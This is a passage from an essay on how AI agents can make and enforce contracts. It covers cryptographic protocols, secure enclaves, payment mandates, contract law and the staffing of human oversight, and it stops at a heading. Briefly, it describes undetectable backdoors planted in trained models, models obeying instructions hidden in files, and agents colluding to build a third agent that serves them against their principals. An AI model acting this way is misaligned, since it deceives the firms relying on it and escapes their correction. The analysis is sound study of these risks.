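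Two firms couldn't use this to hide their prices, because each could subtract its own figure from the total. But they could compute only whether there is room for a deal, which reveals less. In the dataset order, the seller could prepare an answer for each limit the buyer might have, with "no" for $500 and "yes" for $1,000 and $1,500. A technique called oblivious transfer lets the buyer open exactly one entry without the seller learning which. The buyer opens the entry for $1,500, reads "yes", and learns only that the seller would accept some price up to $1,500.

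This replaces a mediator for one job, receiving both firms' limits in private. The firms can still misstate their limits, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result for bargaining still applies.

### Replacing a mediator's advice with messages

Game theorists have studied a similar way to replace a mediator that can only give advice. This mediator hears what the players know, may draw a random number, and privately recommends a move to each. Unlike a delegated mediator, it doesn't move for the players, who can ignore its advice.

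Bárány (1992) showed that in games without private information, four or more players can reproduce a mediator's advice just by talking to each other, provided the plan of advice is stable and its probabilities are rational numbers. His method requires the players to be able to check a record of earlier messages. Ben-Porath (2003) reduced the minimum to three players and allowed private information, but his method needs a stable fallback outcome that is worse for every player than following the advice. The players switch to it if they catch someone cheating.

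Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) extended these results to groups in which several players may misbehave. In their analysis, up to *k* players may join forces for gain and up to *t* others may act unpredictably, for instance because their software is faulty. With *n* players in total, messages can replace the mediator under any of these conditions:

- *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*, with no need to know the players' payoffs
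- *n* > 2*k* + 3*t*, if the payoffs are known and the players have a way to punish cheats
- *n* > *k* + 3*t*, if no player can break the cryptography and a very small gain from cheating is acceptable

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) showed that these thresholds can't be lowered in general without further assumptions. The smallest groups that satisfy them are as follows:

| What the group must withstand | Messages alone | With punishment | With cryptography |
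|---|---|---|---|
| One selfish player | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Two selfish players working together | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| One selfish player and one faulty player | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Two firms can therefore use cryptography to replace an adviser, as long as both are selfish and neither is faulty. But an adviser wouldn't solve the main problem with the dataset order. The order is a prisoner's dilemma, so selfish firms would ignore any advice to cooperate. Messages can't replace a mediator that holds the money or makes the moves, because the firms can't hand control of either to an exchange of messages.

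### Why two parties are the hard case

Even a two-party calculation has a weak point, because one side usually sees the result before the other. Suppose the dataset buyer and seller toss a coin to choose between two judges. The buyer picks heads or tails and sends its choice encrypted, so that the choice can't be changed later. The seller then announces its own pick, and the buyer reveals the key. If the picks match, judge A gets the case, and otherwise judge B does. The buyer knows the result as soon as the seller announces its pick, but the seller has to wait for the key.

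The buyer knows the result before it reveals the key. If it prefers judge A and the picks don't match, it can claim its computer crashed. If the seller then tosses a coin of its own, the buyer gets a second chance, and judge A gets the case 75% of the time.

Cleve (1986) proved that no two-party protocol can remove this advantage completely. Each firm needs a fallback result in case the other goes silent. Before the firms exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent and match only half the time, but by the end they must always match. Over *r* rounds, at least one round must close around 1/*r* of that gap, and a firm that stops at the right moment can bias the outcome by a similar amount. Keeping the bias to around 1% therefore takes on the order of a hundred rounds.

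A rule that whoever stops loses the toss would remove the buyer's reason to stop, but the firms would then need a way to establish who stopped. Without a shared record, the buyer could say that it sent the key and the seller ignored it, and no one could tell whether that was true.

The earlier dispute over $1,000 raises a similar difficulty if the firms calculate the mediator's recommendations together while keeping their evidence secret. A weak firm that saw an offer of $300 might fake a network failure and ask to rerun the calculation, hoping for $500. If any failure led straight to court, faking one would gain it nothing, since a weak firm loses everything to a strong one there. But a genuine failure would then cost the two firms $300 in legal fees.

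Adding a third computer solves the problem. Any two computers that follow the rules can finish the calculation even if the other one stops, provided that every message meant for all three reaches them. The added computer holds only random-looking pieces, so it can't read either firm's secret or decide the result alone. It is still a third party, though a far weaker one than a mediator, and each firm has to trust it not to collude with the other firm.

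### A sealed computer

Secure hardware takes a different approach by letting an ordinary program see both sides' secrets inside a sealed part of a processor. This part, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, encrypts its memory and blocks the rest of the computer, including its owner's software. Two firms could use one like this:

1. They agree on a program and read its code.
2. The processor loads the program and calculates its hash.
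3. The processor signs the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified. This signed report is the remote attestation.
4. Each firm checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
5. Each firm encrypts its secrets so that only the program in the enclave can read them.

The chip maker's key is a trust anchor in the original sense of the term, and anyone who steals or misuses it can produce a convincing report about software that isn't running in an enclave. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* demonstrated an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, using equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a processor and its memory.

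The attack requires physical access to the machine, so neither the buyer nor the seller should host the enclave. A cloud company could host it, but both firms would then depend on that company's physical security. An enclave is much better at protecting secrets than at ensuring a fair outcome, because it can't stop the host from cutting the connection after one firm has received its result and before the other has.

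### A language model inside the computer

A fixed program in an enclave can look for duplicate rows but can't decide whether two research plans overlap. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed using a capable AI model for such judgments. Both sides give the model their private information. The model keeps no memory of the case afterwards, explicit rules control where information may flow, and only certain kinds of answer are allowed. Cryptography could do the same job in principle, but it is far too slow for a problem that needs a large model and is hard to write as a formula.

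*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to selling inventions. An inventor has to reveal an idea before an investor can value it, and the investor can then use it without paying. In the model, both sides send agents into an enclave, where the investor's agent examines the invention and makes an offer. The enclave releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't. In theory, this can remove the risk of theft entirely, unless the invention is worth more than the hardware can safely protect. Limits on what the investor's agent may spend and what the inventor's agent may accept preserve most of the benefit even when agents make mistakes. These results are mathematical, and the paper doesn't test how often real agents make such mistakes.

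This design suits the dataset order because the buyer's agent could read all 10,000 records in the enclave before paying, and the seller would lose nothing if the deal fell through. A verifier that has to open the file would also be unable to sell a copy.

The answers can still leak information. If the model may answer only yes or no, each reply reveals at most one bit, but the bits add up. A seller that could keep asking whether the buyer would accept a certain price would need at most 11 answers to find any limit between $0 and $2,000 to the nearest dollar. The firms therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers, and the limit on questions has to stay in force when the program restarts.

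Attestation also can't show that the model judges well. It can confirm that a certain model received a certain prompt, but that model might still favour related models or obey an instruction hidden in the file. Even a model that judges perfectly depends on the accuracy of its inputs.

CCTI, a new research centre with a £2.4 million ARIA grant, announced in November 2026, is working on the input problem. Its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier that claims a low carbon footprint but won't show its confidential records. CCTI plans to sign data at its source, then use cryptographic proofs to confirm the claim without revealing the records. This could catch a supplier that alters its records later, but not a faulty electricity meter or a working one connected to only half of the factory. Human auditors now do such checks, and CCTI considers them too slow and expensive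 for agents that negotiate at scale.

### An agent that both sides build

The firms could also jointly build a model instead of relying on an outsider's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that two advanced AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. They might also inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. The argument concerns AIs far more capable than people, and nobody has demonstrated any of this with current systems.

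For the inspection of a physical machine, one side could supply a machine that builds copies of itself. In each generation, the other side picks one copy at random and takes it apart to look for tampering, while another copy produces the next generation. If a dishonest builder hides one bad machine beside a clean one, the inspector has a 50% chance of picking the bad one. The chance that a bad line escapes detection for *n* generations is therefore 1/2ⁿ.

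A few generations are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to the builder and successful cheating is worth 5. With two generations, trying to cheat is still worth 1.25 on average, but with three it is worth 0.625, which is less than the honest deal.

This calculation depends on what the inspector can recognise. A machine that looks clean but will start producing bad copies in the last generation has to survive only one random choice, so the builder's cheating goes undetected half the time. The inspector therefore has to show that the machine will never produce a bad copy, which is much harder than showing that it hasn't done so yet. The procedure also needs small devices that detect tampering and protect communication between the two sides, and both sides must already trust them.

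With software, the firms gain nothing by examining more than one copy of an AI model, because a hash can confirm that the copies are identical. If an inspection misses a flaw in one copy, the same inspection will miss it in the others. With the payoffs above, a firm gains by cheating whenever the chance of missing a planted flaw is more than 20%, however many copies the firms examine.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, that no practical amount of testing would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with the complete model and its training data can't find the backdoor. Good test results alone therefore can't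 justify trust in a model that the other side trained, though the proof doesn't show that every language model can hide a backdoor from every inspector.

The two firms would therefore have to watch the training as well as the result. Each would need to know that the agreed training program was the one that ran, and that the other firm hadn't secretly added data that teaches the new agent to favour it. Remote attestation can help confirm which program ran, but not whether the other firm added such data. The firms would also have to agree on who pays, what the agent should value and what happens if one side withdraws. Those terms would make up a new AI-to-AI contract, much larger than a $1,000 order, with no trusted arbiter yet in place to enforce it.

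People are in a worse position than the AIs in this scheme. The supplement argues that humans probably can't tell a trustworthy design from one that will cheat them. A firm that can't judge the new agent has to rely on its own agent's assessment. If the two firms' agents shared an interest that the firms didn't, they could build a third agent that served that interest. ARIA's list of risks includes a similar one, that agents skilled in cryptography could form cartels against humans.

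For now, the firms could more realistically choose an existing open model that neither of them trained, agree on a prompt and run it in an enclave. They then have to trust the company that trained the model, but that company probably has no stake in their order and didn't know about it during training.

### Where the trust goes

Cryptography comes closest to removing trust, but only for keeping secrets and calculating correctly. The other methods mostly move it.

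| Method | Trust it removes | Trust the firms still need |
|---|---|---|
| A smart contract that the agents write | In an escrow holder that could keep the money | In the code, the ledger and whoever reports on performance |
| A protocol in Pact | None, though it can expose a bad deal before signing | In the other side to follow the protocol |
| Secure multi-party computation | In a mediator that hears both secrets | In honest inputs, and in the other side not to stop early |
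| Messages among the players | In an adviser, if the group is large enough or uses cryptography | In someone else to enforce anything the players would rather not do |
| A fixed program in secure hardware | In an operator that could read the data or change the program | In the chip maker, the host and honest inputs |
| A language model in secure hardware | In a human or firm that would have to read both sides' secrets | In the same parties, plus the model's judgement and its developer |
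| A jointly built agent | In an outside developer | In the inspection and in the other side's conduct during training |

Moving trust can still be worthwhile. A chip maker that sells millions of processors has much more to lose from a forged attestation than a small escrow company has from stealing $1,000, and it has no stake in which firm wins. But one flaw in its chips could simultaneously affect every contract that relies on them, so a method that is safe enough for one small order may be too risky for a whole market.

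For the dataset order, an enclave at a cloud company could test every row and use a language model to check the doubtful ones. If the model wrongly interpreted "cleaned" as allowing blank fields, the attestation would confirm only that the agreed model had produced that result.

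## Why make a human the trust anchor?

A person who knows data cleaning could open the file and see that the model had misread the contract. But a person can be the trust anchor for an AI-to-AI contract in three roles, and an argument for one may not support another. A principal authorises an agent, a guarantor takes responsibility for someone else's promise, and a neutral overseer supervises the mediator or judge and can overrule it.

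| | Principal | Guarantor | Neutral overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset order | The buyer's manager | Someone who repays the buyer if the seller does not deliver | An engineer whom both firms accept |
| Takes whose side | Her own firm's | That of whoever received the promise | Neither |
| Main argument for the role | The law needs someone to bind | The promise needs someone who can pay or be trusted | Models can share errors and may have flawed values |

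### Agents can sign, but people and firms owe

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute for US states, lets two parties' software agents form a contract. In the Massachusetts General Court's published version, *Section 14*, this holds "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the terms. The reasoning is that the intention to make a contract comes from the people who program and use the agents.

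The United Nations trade law commission took the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 for countries to copy into their own law. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide. Four articles matter most here:

- **Article 5:** a court may not refuse to enforce a contract only because no person reviewed it.
- **Article 7:** the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise it belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
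- **Article 8 (optional):** one side may not rely on the other's automated action if the other could not reasonably have expected it and the first side knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.
- **Article 10:** using an automated system does not excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

Suppose the buyer's agent mistakenly offers $10,000 for the $1,000 dataset. Article 7 attributes the offer to the buyer. In a country that has adopted article 8, the seller probably could not hold the buyer to it, because the seller would realise that nobody meant to pay ten times the normal price. An offer of $1,200, though, would probably bind the buyer.

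Article 7 determines only which person an agent's action is attributed to. Other law, such as the rules on mistake and breach, determines what that person owes. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so the agent itself never owes anything. UNCITRAL also starts from the principle that whoever uses such a system in trade bears the risk of its output.

This is a good argument for having a principal, but not for having a human review anything. The law requires a "person" who can owe money, and a company counts as one. Both texts exist partly to keep contracts valid when no human has reviewed them. Liability also doesn't help much if the company has no assets or the sum is too small to sue over.

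The Model Law also does not cover the conduct of outside service providers, so it does not settle what a mediator's operator owes the two firms. The operator may even write the procedure for deciding which firm an act is attributed to, because platform rules that both firms have accepted count as their agreement. Standard terms could eventually make such rules fairer. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains some, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

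### From a person's signature to an agent's purchase

A seller needs to know whose agent it is dealing with before it delivers. Many agents act as if they were their user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which the agent presents a token that names both the user and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that the other side should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is doing. The paper's design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to, for example, their calendar.

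Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, applies the idea to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025, and further work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for login standards. Suppose the buyer's manager wants her agent to buy a dataset while she is away, for at most $1,200. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the worked examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

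1. The agent drafts "open mandates" that list her conditions, such as the item, the permitted sellers and the budget.
2. A trusted screen shows her the conditions, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates with her key. No language model may run this screen, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker.
3. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
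4. The agent finds the dataset for $1,000, and the seller signs a statement of the item and price.
5. The agent signs "closed mandates" for this purchase. Hashes tie them to the seller's statement and to the manager's conditions.
6. The seller checks the conditions on the purchase, and the payment companies check the conditions on the payment. If everything matches, the payment goes through and both sides of the check issue signed receipts.

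A seller that is unsure whether it can meet the conditions can call the manager back to approve the final purchase herself.

The chain of signatures then ends at the manager only if her own key signed the mandates. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign in the user's place. In that case, the seller relies on the provider's claim that the manager agreed, so the trust anchor is a company.

| Question after the sale | Does the chain of signatures answer it? |
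|---|---|
| Did the manager approve these conditions? | Yes, if her own key signed them and nobody else controlled it |
| Did the agent stay within them? | Yes, for conditions that a program can check |
| Was she allowed to spend the firm's money? | Only with a check of the firm's own records |
| Did she understand what she approved? | No |
| Was $1,000 a good price? | No |
| Is the file clean? | No |

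An agent can sign validly and still exceed its authority. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the company record that governs what employees may sign, and reserving part of the budget before each purchase. Without the reservation, three agents with valid $1,000 mandates could together spend $3,000 against a manager's $2,000 monthly limit. An agent could also use the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids a second attempt unless the agent has received a rejection for the first, and *Provable Authority* mentions work by Lan and colleagues that would enforce single use instead of relying on the agent to comply.

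An agent can also have permission to do something it is unable to do. In a hypothetical example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent has the doctor's full access to a patient portal but cannot process video, so it makes a diagnosis without considering a specialist's recorded assessment. They propose attaching such limits to the agent's credentials.

Nothing in the chain shows whether the deal was wise. The essay *Where Agents Make the Deal*, by a consultant on agent commerce, points out that AP2 proves an agent's authority to buy but does not cover how two agents negotiate. It recommends putting firm limits in the signed mandate and keeping preferences, such as how urgently the buyer needs the file, in a private profile. The limits can also be sensitive. AP2 sends the budget to the payment companies, so a seller that processes its own payments could learn after the sale that the buyer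 would have paid up to $1,200, and charge more next time.

AP2 has two gaps that matter especially for contracts between agents. It does not yet cover an agent that passes its authority to another agent, as a subcontract would require. It also leaves dispute resolution to others, although its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each side saw.

### Errors that a human might not share

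So far, no one has needed a human to look at the file. The case for having a human look at it rests on two other arguments, which mainly support having a neutral overseer.

One reason to make a human the trust anchor is that a human's errors are independent of a model's. Suppose a flaw makes a model misread 5% of contracts. A second copy of the model would catch none of these errors, but an engineer who catches 70% of them would cut the rate to 1.5%. She can be less accurate than the model overall and still be useful, as long as she makes different mistakes.

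Much of that benefit disappears if she reads only the model's summary of the dispute, which will probably leave out whatever the model overlooked. If she then misses 90% of the misreadings, 4.5% of contracts still go wrong. She will also overrule some correct verdicts.

Independence can also come from sources other than people. A fixed program makes different mistakes from a language model, and so, to some extent, does a model from another developer. People and models can also share mistakes, since models learn from human writing and an ambiguous clause may mislead both. The argument therefore supports using a different kind of reader, and a human expert is one of the most different kinds available.

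### The power to correct

The other argument is that current AI models may be mistaken or have flawed values. For this reason, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them generally to put safety first when their aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

This is a reason to give someone the power to stop or change a mediator, but it does not mean a person must approve every contract. Suppose a mediator favours large customers and costs small suppliers $50 per deal. Few suppliers would dispute a $50 loss, but the losses would total $500,000 after 10,000 deals. An overseer who noticed the pattern after 500 deals and replaced the mediator would limit the loss to $25,000.

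An overseer's power to correct the mediator conflicts with the main attraction of automatic enforcement. In the travel contract, the family could not veto the agency's €300 once the agent had proved that it had met the goal. If an overseer could reverse any payment, the agency would have to trust her as well as the proof. The firms could limit her powers. For example, they could let her stop the mediator from taking new contracts and freeze a disputed payment for a few days, but not redirect it. The drawback is that some contracts would then run to the end under a flawed mediator.

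Anthropic says its reasoning applies to the current phase of AI development. If researchers learn to verify a model's values reliably, humans will have less need to correct it, but contracts will still need someone who can pay damages unless the law starts to treat AI systems as persons.

### People who answer for a promise

A guarantor helps when the principal might be unable or unwilling to pay. For the dataset order, she might promise to refund the buyer's $1,000 if the seller does not deliver. To break even, she would have to charge at least her expected loss. If sellers failed to deliver as often as ContractSim's caterers broke their contracts with a cooperative customer, that loss would be $161 to $417 per order, a large part of the $900 that the deal creates. If sellers told their agents to comply, the loss would be at most $131. So the guarantor has a strong reason to find out what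 the seller told its agent, and a seller that wants a low fee has a reason to show her.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* uses guarantors for a more unusual purpose. An AI company wants safe and useful work from a model whose goals may differ from its own, and offers to compensate the model later. The model cannot sue, because it is not a legal person. The proposal, which grew out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil, works around this by using people who can:

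1. The AI names several people whom it trusts.
2. The company signs a contract with each of them. The person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company. The company agrees to pay the person if the AI does what the deal requires and would spend the money acceptably.
3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks.
4. If the company does not pay, the person can sue it, and promises to spend any settlement as the AI asks.

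US contract law normally requires the person to take on a duty in return for the payment, and the public recommendation is that duty. The law therefore enforces the company's promise to the person, but not the person's promise to the AI, so the scheme still depends on the person's honesty.

Spreading the money among several people lowers the risk of losing everything. If each has an independent 10% chance of breaking the promise, the AI loses 10% of the money on average whether it relies on one person or ten, but the chance of getting nothing falls from one in ten to one in ten billion. Their failures may not be independent, though. For example, a law against paying AIs would stop every guarantor in the country that passed it, which is one reason to choose people from several countries.

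The AI would also need to know that these people had really agreed. Commenters on the proposal point out that a company could fake the AI's whole environment, including the contract. Digital signatures do not solve this, because the AI needs each guarantor's real public key to check them, and the company may have supplied fake keys. A participant in the same discussion says that promises are more believable when the AI can use the internet freely, because the company would find a video call with a guarantor harder to fake than an email. But that freedom also makes the AI harder to monitor, and AI-generated video makes calls easier to fake.

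This problem is much easier for two firms. The buyer has no reason to deceive its own agent about the guarantor. An employee can phone her, meet her or look her up in a public register, and then store her public key in the agent's settings. The seller could not fake all of that without controlling the buyer's systems. The agent knows the guarantor exists because its principal, the buyer, has checked, so its trust in her depends on its trust in the buyer.

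The proposal's supporters agree that it needs an AI whose goals persist for years, and they did not think existing models had such goals. One critic worries that researchers would feel obliged to whichever models are best at manipulating people. An AI that picks its own guarantors might also pick the most persuadable. Neither problem applies to an ordinary guarantee, where the buyer who relies on the guarantor also has to accept her.

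### Partisan, bribable and perhaps unnecessary

The buyer's manager will not judge the buyer's complaint fairly. As principal, she does not need to be impartial, because she is deciding what her firm will accept, and her bias makes her more likely to notice terms that would hurt it. That bias becomes a problem when a contract also gives her the final say on the seller's work, as *ERC-8183* allows.

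Bribery is a bigger problem for a neutral overseer, especially a named one. The contract could reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve. If each person has a 30% chance of reporting a bribe, a seller that has to approach both faces a 51% chance of exposure. Limiting the overseer's powers also helps. Someone who can only freeze a payment can do less for a briber, although a rival of the seller might still pay for a freeze.

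Threats are harder to deal with, because the victim may be too frightened to report them. Choosing the overseers at random after a dispute begins would at least give an attacker less time to find them. This wouldn't protect a guarantor, because people have to know who she is before they can rely on her promise.

If a model replaced these people, somebody could still bribe whoever controls its prompt. A trick that fools one copy of the model may also fool all the others, whereas a bribe influences only the person who takes it.

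A more radical objection is that capable AIs may not need human courts. They might jointly build an agent they all trust, or refuse to use the courts at all. In the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, one commenter doubts that courts staffed by humans would be impartial between an AI and a human. Weil's scheme partly addresses this by making a human the claimant. Another commenter argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. The proposal covers only AIs too weak to take control, so this objection still applies to stronger systems.

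A dispute over the dataset is different because the two sides are firms, which own the money and the file under human law. A settlement between their agents is worth little to the buyer if its bank and the courts refuse to recognise it. Agents that controlled the money themselves might not need courts, but their principals would then have lost the power to correct them. That loss is a reason to keep the courts involved.

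### Does the job matter more than who holds it?

Some of the benefits of human oversight may come simply from putting somebody in charge. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of Claude agents, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task, the team built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the team to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. The team could not do both, because that budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis.

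Teams of the three models with the largest gaps caught far fewer sepsis cases than a single agent did. The researchers then tried about a dozen changes. In one, the manager named a programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager also wrote a document listing the safety requirements. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, in percentage points.

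| Model | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

Teams with a lead were more likely to test the complete program, notice missed cases and try to fix them. These differences statistically account for 76% of the lead's average benefit, but Srinivasan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the behaviours caused the benefit, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

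The lead helped much less in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. A lead alone raised the safety score by 1.5 points on average, and a lead with a document raised it by 8.5, while a single agent scored 12.4 points above the ordinary team. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, the researchers added an "ethics lead" from outside the chain of command, which is closer to a neutral overseer. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

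An AI held the role every time, and in the programming tasks it ran on the same model as the other agents. So a clearly assigned role can help even when no human fills it. But no team had a human lead, so the experiment cannot show whether a person would have done better or worse, and it does not answer the main arguments for using one. A lead that runs on the same model may share the other agents' misreadings and flawed values, and it cannot pay damages. The agents also worked for one principal, whereas an overseer of the dataset order needs authority from two firms that want different things.

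The less successful arrangements are useful for deciding how to appoint a human. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help, even though each could change any file. Sending all concerns to the manager, who was responsible but could not edit files, did not reliably help either. The safety lead had both sole responsibility and the power to act. By analogy, the two firms should name one engineer and let her open the file, run the tests and freeze the payment.

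That advice conflicts with using two people to deter bribery, because each may assume the other has done the checking. The firms could make one engineer responsible for the check and have the second repeat a small part of it without seeing the first one's answers.

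## Which decisions should go to a human, and how many can people check?

One engineer can oversee one dataset order. But if agents in a marketplace sign 10,000 contracts a day and each takes five minutes to review, checking a day's contracts would take about 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts.

At $50 an hour, five minutes of human review costs about $4, which is small for a dataset order that creates $900 of value but far too much for a £0.02 pollution payment. Review also slows down agents that could otherwise close a deal in seconds. Because approval comes before performance, a reviewer can reject a bad price or a vague definition of "cleaned" but can't see whether the seller will deliver, and adding more staff would not solve this.

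### Five uses of a reviewer's time

The workloads below are for 10,000 contracts a day. The figures for limits and disputes depend on assumptions explained under the table.

| Arrangement | Catches | Misses | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every contract | Bad terms, before they bind anyone | Later breach, and anything that five minutes' reading does not reveal | 104 |
| Set limits in advance | Orders above a price or outside a list | Bad deals within the limits | 13 |
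| Rule on disputes | Faults that one side notices and pursues | Unnoticed faults, small losses and harm to outsiders | 25 |
| Audit a random sample | Breaches that nobody reported, and patterns across contracts | Most individual breaches | 21 |
| Stop the system or revoke an agent's authority | Harm that would otherwise continue | Harm done before anyone notices | A few, on call day and night |

A person can set a limit in advance with an ordinary instruction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an order to buy two tickets for a particular concert, with a price cap of $400. Under general agency law, such an instruction gives an agent express authority to bind its principal, but the law firm notes that courts had not yet applied these rules to autonomous AI. A program can enforce this cap and another on total spending, but a person has to decide about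 orders that exceed either. If 2% of 10,000 daily contracts exceed a cap and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 100 hours of work a day.

If people rule only on disputes, they can rely on the parties to report faults, since the buyer will open the file anyway. But a buyer won't complain about a fault it can't see, and customers who pay more because two sellers fixed their prices aren't parties to the contract. Disputes also take longer to decide than approvals. If 1% of 10,000 contracts a day end in a dispute and each ruling takes two hours, the rulings take 200 hours a day.

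An overseer can stop an agent only after noticing a problem, and contracts keep going through until then. At 10,000 contracts a day, an overseer who takes three hours to spot a fault and act lets another 1,250 through. Stopping an agent also does not cancel the contracts it has already signed. If an overseer stops the dataset seller's agent halfway through cleaning the data, the seller still owes the buyer a file.

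### How much auditing is enough?

An audit can deter breaches that it never sees. Let *a* be the share of contracts that auditors check, *d* the chance that an audit finds a breach, and *B* the bond that a seller forfeits when caught. Doing nothing saves the dataset seller $600 but costs it *adB* on average, so cheating is the worse choice when *adB* is more than $600. In general, with *G* for the gain from cheating, the condition is

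*a* × *d* × *B* > *G*.

With a $6,000 bond and audits that find half of all breaches, auditors have to check more than 20% of contracts. That takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people. The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Chance that an audit finds a breach | Bond | Share to audit | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,000 | More than 20% | 21 |
| 25% | $6,000 | More than 40% | 42 |
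| 50% | $2,000 | More than 60% | 63 |
| 10% | $6,000 | Even 100% only makes cheating break even | – |
| 50% | $1,000 | No share is enough | – |

More careful audits do not always save labour. The total time is proportional to the minutes per audit divided by *d*. If an audit takes ten minutes and finds 80% of breaches, auditors need to check only 12.5% of contracts, but this takes 208 hours, more than before. Doubling the time per audit saves labour only if it more than doubles the detection rate.

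A $6,000 bond is large for a $1,000 order, so a seller with ten open orders may ask to post one bond for all of them. A shared bond would not deter the seller from cheating on all ten, which would save it $6,000. If auditors check 20% of contracts and catch half of the breaches in those they check, the seller has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once, so it would lose only $3,900 on average. Auditors also have to keep secret which orders they will check until after delivery, because a seller that knows can fulfill those orders properly and cheat on the rest.

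Audits would also penalize some honest sellers. If audits wrongly fail 2% of honest sellers, 2,000 audits a day would produce up to 40 undeserved forfeits of $6,000 each. Those sellers would want to appeal, and at two hours per appeal, 40 appeals a day would occupy another ten people.

The formula assumes a seller that weighs its chances, so it doesn't apply to mistakes. In ContractSim, more than a third of the caterers' breaches were planning failures, and a bond can't deter an agent from accidentally running out of tomatoes. Audits are still useful because they reveal how common such failures are. Auditors who catch half of the faults they see need to check about 600 contracts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of contracts. That takes 50 hours, far less than deterrence requires, and it gives the person with the stop button evidence for deciding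 whether to use it.

An operator could combine the arrangements that need less staff time, so that people decide only on exceptions, audits and disputes. This would take about 467 hours, or 58 people instead of the 104 needed to approve every contract, and most of that time would go to contracts with some sign of trouble. But if 3% of contracts ended in a dispute instead of 1%, the combination would need more people than approving them all.

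### Disputes that no formula settles

Some disputes will arise however carefully the agents draft a contract, because no contract covers every situation. Suppose that after the firms sign the dataset contract, 200 of the 10,000 customers use a legal right to have their details erased. The seller complies and delivers a file with 200 gaps. The contract required a file with no missing values, so an automatic test reports a breach. The seller replies that the law required it to erase the details. The firms might have agreed on a 2% discount, replacement records or cancellation, but they never discussed this situation.

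The two firms could have added clauses about erasure and every other event they could think of. But 20 events that may or may not happen can combine in more than a million ways, and the right response to one event may depend on which others happen. Some obligations are also hard to define. Both firms may know that the seller's staff were unhelpful when the buyer had questions, yet have no record that would prove it to a program.

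A formula still gives an answer in such cases, but the firms never considered the question it answers. An arbitrary answer is fine for a $20 discount, and cheaper than asking anyone, but for a year-long supply agreement the firms will want someone with the authority to work out what they would have agreed. A language model might do this well, but its errors are hardest to predict in new kinds of cases, and a bad precedent there could spread to thousands of contracts, so there is a strong reason to send these cases to a human. The marketplace can then add the human's ruling to its standard terms, so that a program can handle the next erasure.

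*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, builds a dispute procedure for agents around this point. It says that a valid set of cryptographic proofs does not show that a party has satisfied the contract, and that every earlier design was built on the assumption that it does. The first claim is right, but the second is overstated, because *Proof-Carrying Contracts* states that its guarantee depends on whether the clauses capture what the parties want.

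### A record of the terms

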